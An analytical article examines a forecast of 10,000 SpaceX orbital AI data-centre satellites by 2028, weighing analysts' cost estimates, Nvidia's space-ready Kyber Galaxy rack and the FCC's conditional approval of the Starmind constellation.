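The lenders who want to keep their chips on the ground may insist on it anyway. *贵3倍也要上天，国际巨头押注太空算力到底在赌什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, relays a press report of 20 November that puts the financing at about $44 billion. The site labels the article as AI-generated, so its details need more caution than usual. At $8 million per rack, $44 billion would buy 5,500 racks, close to FUNDA's 6,000. The loan may be paying for that order, in which case the lenders' terms could keep most of the racks on Earth. But SpaceX is buying tens of thousands of racks, so the similar size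 is weak evidence for this.

### Analysts who expect orbit to take longer

Most of the sceptical estimates predict the year in which orbital computing could compete on cost with data centres on the ground, not how many gigawatts will be in orbit in 2028. They still bear on Pu's forecast, because a company has less reason to launch 10,000 racks while each would be more profitable on the ground.

钛媒体 summarizes several of these estimates. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that an installation of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs, with a total power of 30.5 kilowatts, would cost about $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground. The GPUs would cost nearly the same in both places, but everything else would cost $3.1 million in orbit, including $1.6 million for the launch, compared with $380,000 for a share of a building on the ground.

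Per hour of use, the gap was wider still, at $8.64 per GPU in orbit, or 3.6 times the $2.37 on the ground. Operators have to recover the cost of a satellite in about five years, compared with fifteen for a building. SemiAnalysis also allowed 26% for spare equipment in orbit, where nobody can replace a broken part, and 5% on the ground.

The launch cost in this comparison is $100,000 per GPU, but Starship should lower it considerably. SemiAnalysis estimates that launches on today's reusable rockets cost $1,400 to $2,700 per kilogram. At those prices, launching a 2.1-ton AI1 with 72 GPUs would cost $41,000 to $79,000 per GPU. At $250 per kilogram, which SemiAnalysis thinks Starship has to reach, the launch would cost about $7,300 per GPU, or 7% of the price of the rack, and less than the satellite itself.

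Even so, in SemiAnalysis's base case, computing in orbit costs about 30% more than on the ground in the early 2030s, which it considers close enough for the first large deployments. It expects the costs to become equal only around 2040. Bain, a consulting firm, thinks orbit could become cheaper in the mid-2030s at the earliest. BCG, another consulting firm, considers it most likely that orbital data centers will have 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing market by 2040. Having 5 GW in orbit in 2028 would be several years ahead of any of these timetables.

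SpaceX could well put computing in orbit sooner than these firms expect. It pays only its own costs for a launch, it has told investors that it will do this, and some customers might pay extra for computing that needs no grid connection. SemiAnalysis describes a "Musk scenario" in which power plants and permits keep limiting data centers on the ground while chip factories keep expanding, leaving companies with chips they can't power. Even in that scenario, computing in orbit doesn't match the cost of computing on the ground until the early 2030s.

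SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the scenario to happen. It thinks the shortage of power on the ground will ease between 2027 and 2029, when SpaceX wants to deploy its satellites, and that chips will stay scarce until after 2032. Satellites can get around a shortage of power on the ground, but they need the same chips as data centers there. This is a better argument against Pu's date than the cost comparison, because it doesn't depend on what Starship will cost. But forecasts of power shortages have a poor record too, and if this one lasts two years longer than SemiAnalysis expects, SpaceX will have its reason to launch.

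So far, the largest AI computers in orbit use only kilowatts of power. On 1 October Google launched a prototype satellite with four of its own AI chips, which can run for only about 15 minutes at a time because of limits on power and cooling. AI1 has to run 72 GPUs continuously on 120 kilowatts or more.

### Kyber Galaxy

On 1 December, Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack for use in space, at its developer conference in Washington. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a machine that links 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into a single system, as the ground rack does, but without cables and in about a third of the space. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said it weighs half a metric ton, about a third as much as the ground rack.

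Nvidia adapted the electronics for orbit so that they tolerate more radiation and can recover from *single-event upsets*, in which a charged particle flips a bit in memory or a processor and corrupts a calculation. It also chose materials that give off little vapor in a vacuum, since the vapor could settle on and cloud the lenses of the laser links.

Kyber Galaxy's weight is the most useful new figure for judging AI1. If it is a third as heavy as the ground rack, the ground rack weighs about 1.5 tons. AI1 weighs 2.1 tons, which would leave about 600 kilograms for the solar panels, radiator, thrusters and everything else. The radiator alone would weigh 420 to 880 kilograms by Forethought's figures, so SpaceX could hardly have flown the ground rack on AI1.

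TechSpot points out that the half ton may or may not include the radiators and solar panels. It probably doesn't, because Nvidia says on its product page that its partners will provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launches. For Starmind, SpaceX would provide all of these, so it would still have to develop the light radiator and the very large panels. Kyber Galaxy helps only by leaving more weight for them.

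### The missing power figure

Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much power Kyber Galaxy draws, so we can only estimate it from what the company has published. The actual figure would be the most direct check on Pu's 280 to 400 kilowatts.

Nvidia advertises "Vera Rubin NVL72-class" performance for Kyber Galaxy. If this means the full speed of the ground rack, Kyber Galaxy should draw about as much power, roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts at most, because it has the same chips. Only the more powerful AI1 that Musk reportedly described in July could supply that much. But Nvidia could also use "class" for a machine that runs 10% or 20% slower.

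The machine seems unlikely to reach Pu's figures. A rack that draws 230 kilowatts in a third of the volume produces three times as much heat per liter as the ground version. At 400 kilowatts it would produce more than five times as much, and the cooling liquid would have to carry that heat away through much narrower spaces. Engineers might manage that, but they would have no obvious reason to try, because the chips are the same and every extra kilowatt makes the panels and the radiator heavier.

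The launch date is also vague. Nvidia plans a first launch in 2027, but according to TechSpot, its announcement gives no firm delivery date and includes the usual warning that features will be offered when and if they are available. 钛媒体 reports that Kyber Galaxy will fly in the third quarter of 2027. That is before Musk's date for the first AI1, so if it's correct, either the first machine will fly on another satellite or SpaceX has moved AI1 forward. An early test flight would give engineers a few months to see how radiation affects the electronics, though by FUNDA's schedule the factory would already be building racks in quantity.

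### Is Kyber Galaxy the same machine as Kessel?

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are both versions of the Vera Rubin NVL72 with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Neither has cables between the trays, and SpaceX plans to use both in orbit. The Kyber Galaxy name also matches SemiAnalysis's earlier description of Kessel as a miniature version of Nvidia's Kyber rack.

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy differ mainly in who makes them and for whom. Kessel is SpaceX's own rack, with most parts coming from suppliers that SpaceX chooses, and is meant for use both on the ground and in orbit. Kyber Galaxy is an Nvidia product for space. SpaceX is the only customer Nvidia has named, but the two companies expect to publish a reference design that other space companies can build on. Nvidia doesn't mention Kessel on Kyber Galaxy's product page.

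Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are most likely closely related products that share a circuit-board design, with Kessel as the code name for SpaceX's version and Kyber Galaxy as Nvidia's product name for the space version. They could also be the same machine, because a code name often disappears once a product has an official name. But Kessel's nine switch trays sound like the layout of a full-sized rack, and a data center in Tennessee doesn't need materials chosen for a vacuum.

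If Kyber Galaxy is a separate product, orders for its special parts would be a far better guide than Kessel orders to the number of racks going to orbit. The Kessel orders that Pu and FUNDA appear to have counted could then be mostly or entirely for use on the ground.

Nvidia's product page also describes a smaller "NVL4-class" version, which would have four GPUs and suit satellites that analyze their own images of the Earth. Any later count of Kyber Galaxy systems in orbit will need to list the two sizes separately, because one large system equals 18 small ones.

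### The FCC's decision

On 25 November, between the forecast and Nvidia's announcement, the FCC authorized SpaceX's Starmind constellation of up to one million satellites, the number the company had applied for in January. It was the first US approval of an orbital data center constellation, although Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, counts nine companies with such plans, five of them American.

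According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), the FCC's order describes SpaceX's application as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". The FCC approved six layers between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, although SpaceX had asked to go up to 2,000.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (2026) explains that the satellites may use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, to report their condition and receive commands. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting at once if its signals cause them documented harm. The radio restriction hardly limits computing capacity, since SpaceX always meant to send the data through Starlink's lasers. But it makes Starmind dependent on Starlink, because SpaceX couldn't sell computing from a satellite without a working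 laser link, even though the satellite could still receive emergency commands.

The FCC postponed its decision on how SpaceX may dispose of some of the satellites at the end of their lives. Operators normally let old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, but SpaceX had asked to dispose of certain ones in other ways. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX still has to give the agency a debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometers, which affects four of the six layers. Above that height, the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay in orbit for decades.

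AI1 should be able to avoid the problem, because SpaceX planned in June to fly it at 600 kilometers. In *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, Boucher (2026) expects the first Starmind satellites to fly just below Canadian satellites already in orbit. A broken AI1 would also come down sooner than most satellites from the same height, because its surface is very large for its weight and the thin air slows it more.

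### Room for 10,000 satellites

Pu's 10,000 satellites are 1% of the number the FCC authorized, so the license is no obstacle. They should also fit physically, even if SpaceX can use only one of the lower layers.

A circular orbit at 600 kilometers is about 43,800 kilometers long. If all 10,000 satellites shared one such orbit, they would be only 4.4 kilometers apart, far too close for machines 70 meters wide. But in its application, SpaceX described layers up to 50 kilometers thick. With 50 orbits stacked a kilometer apart, each would hold 200 satellites spaced about 220 kilometers apart. Real orbits aren't perfectly round, so SpaceX would have to control the altitudes carefully, and it could gain more room by tilting some of the orbits slightly.

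The satellites' direction of travel matters more than their spacing. To stay in sunlight, they would follow the line between day and night around the Earth, which they could do in either direction. Satellites going opposite ways in nearly the same plane would meet almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers per second. SpaceX could avoid this with its first 10,000 satellites by sending them all the same way or by keeping those going opposite ways at different altitudes. Avoiding it would be much harder with a million satellites and other companies in the same orbits.

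Amazon's satellite company, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society raised objections before the FCC, including the risk of collisions. The astronomers also worry about brightness, because the sunlight that makes these orbits attractive for computing would make the satellites visible from places where it is dawn or dusk. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, asked for a technical review that also covered the effects of frequent launches and of satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Smith reports that the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The opponents can still ask for a review of the decision or go to court, but only an order suspending the license would likely delay launches in 2028.

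The FCC's deadlines are loose. SpaceX must have one satellite working by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full constellation by 2040. That gives it twelve years to launch the first half, twice as long as the FCC normally allows. It could have no satellites in orbit almost five years after Pu's date and still keep its license. If it had 10,000 by the end of 2028, it would need another 90,000 in the following seven years to meet the 2035 deadline.
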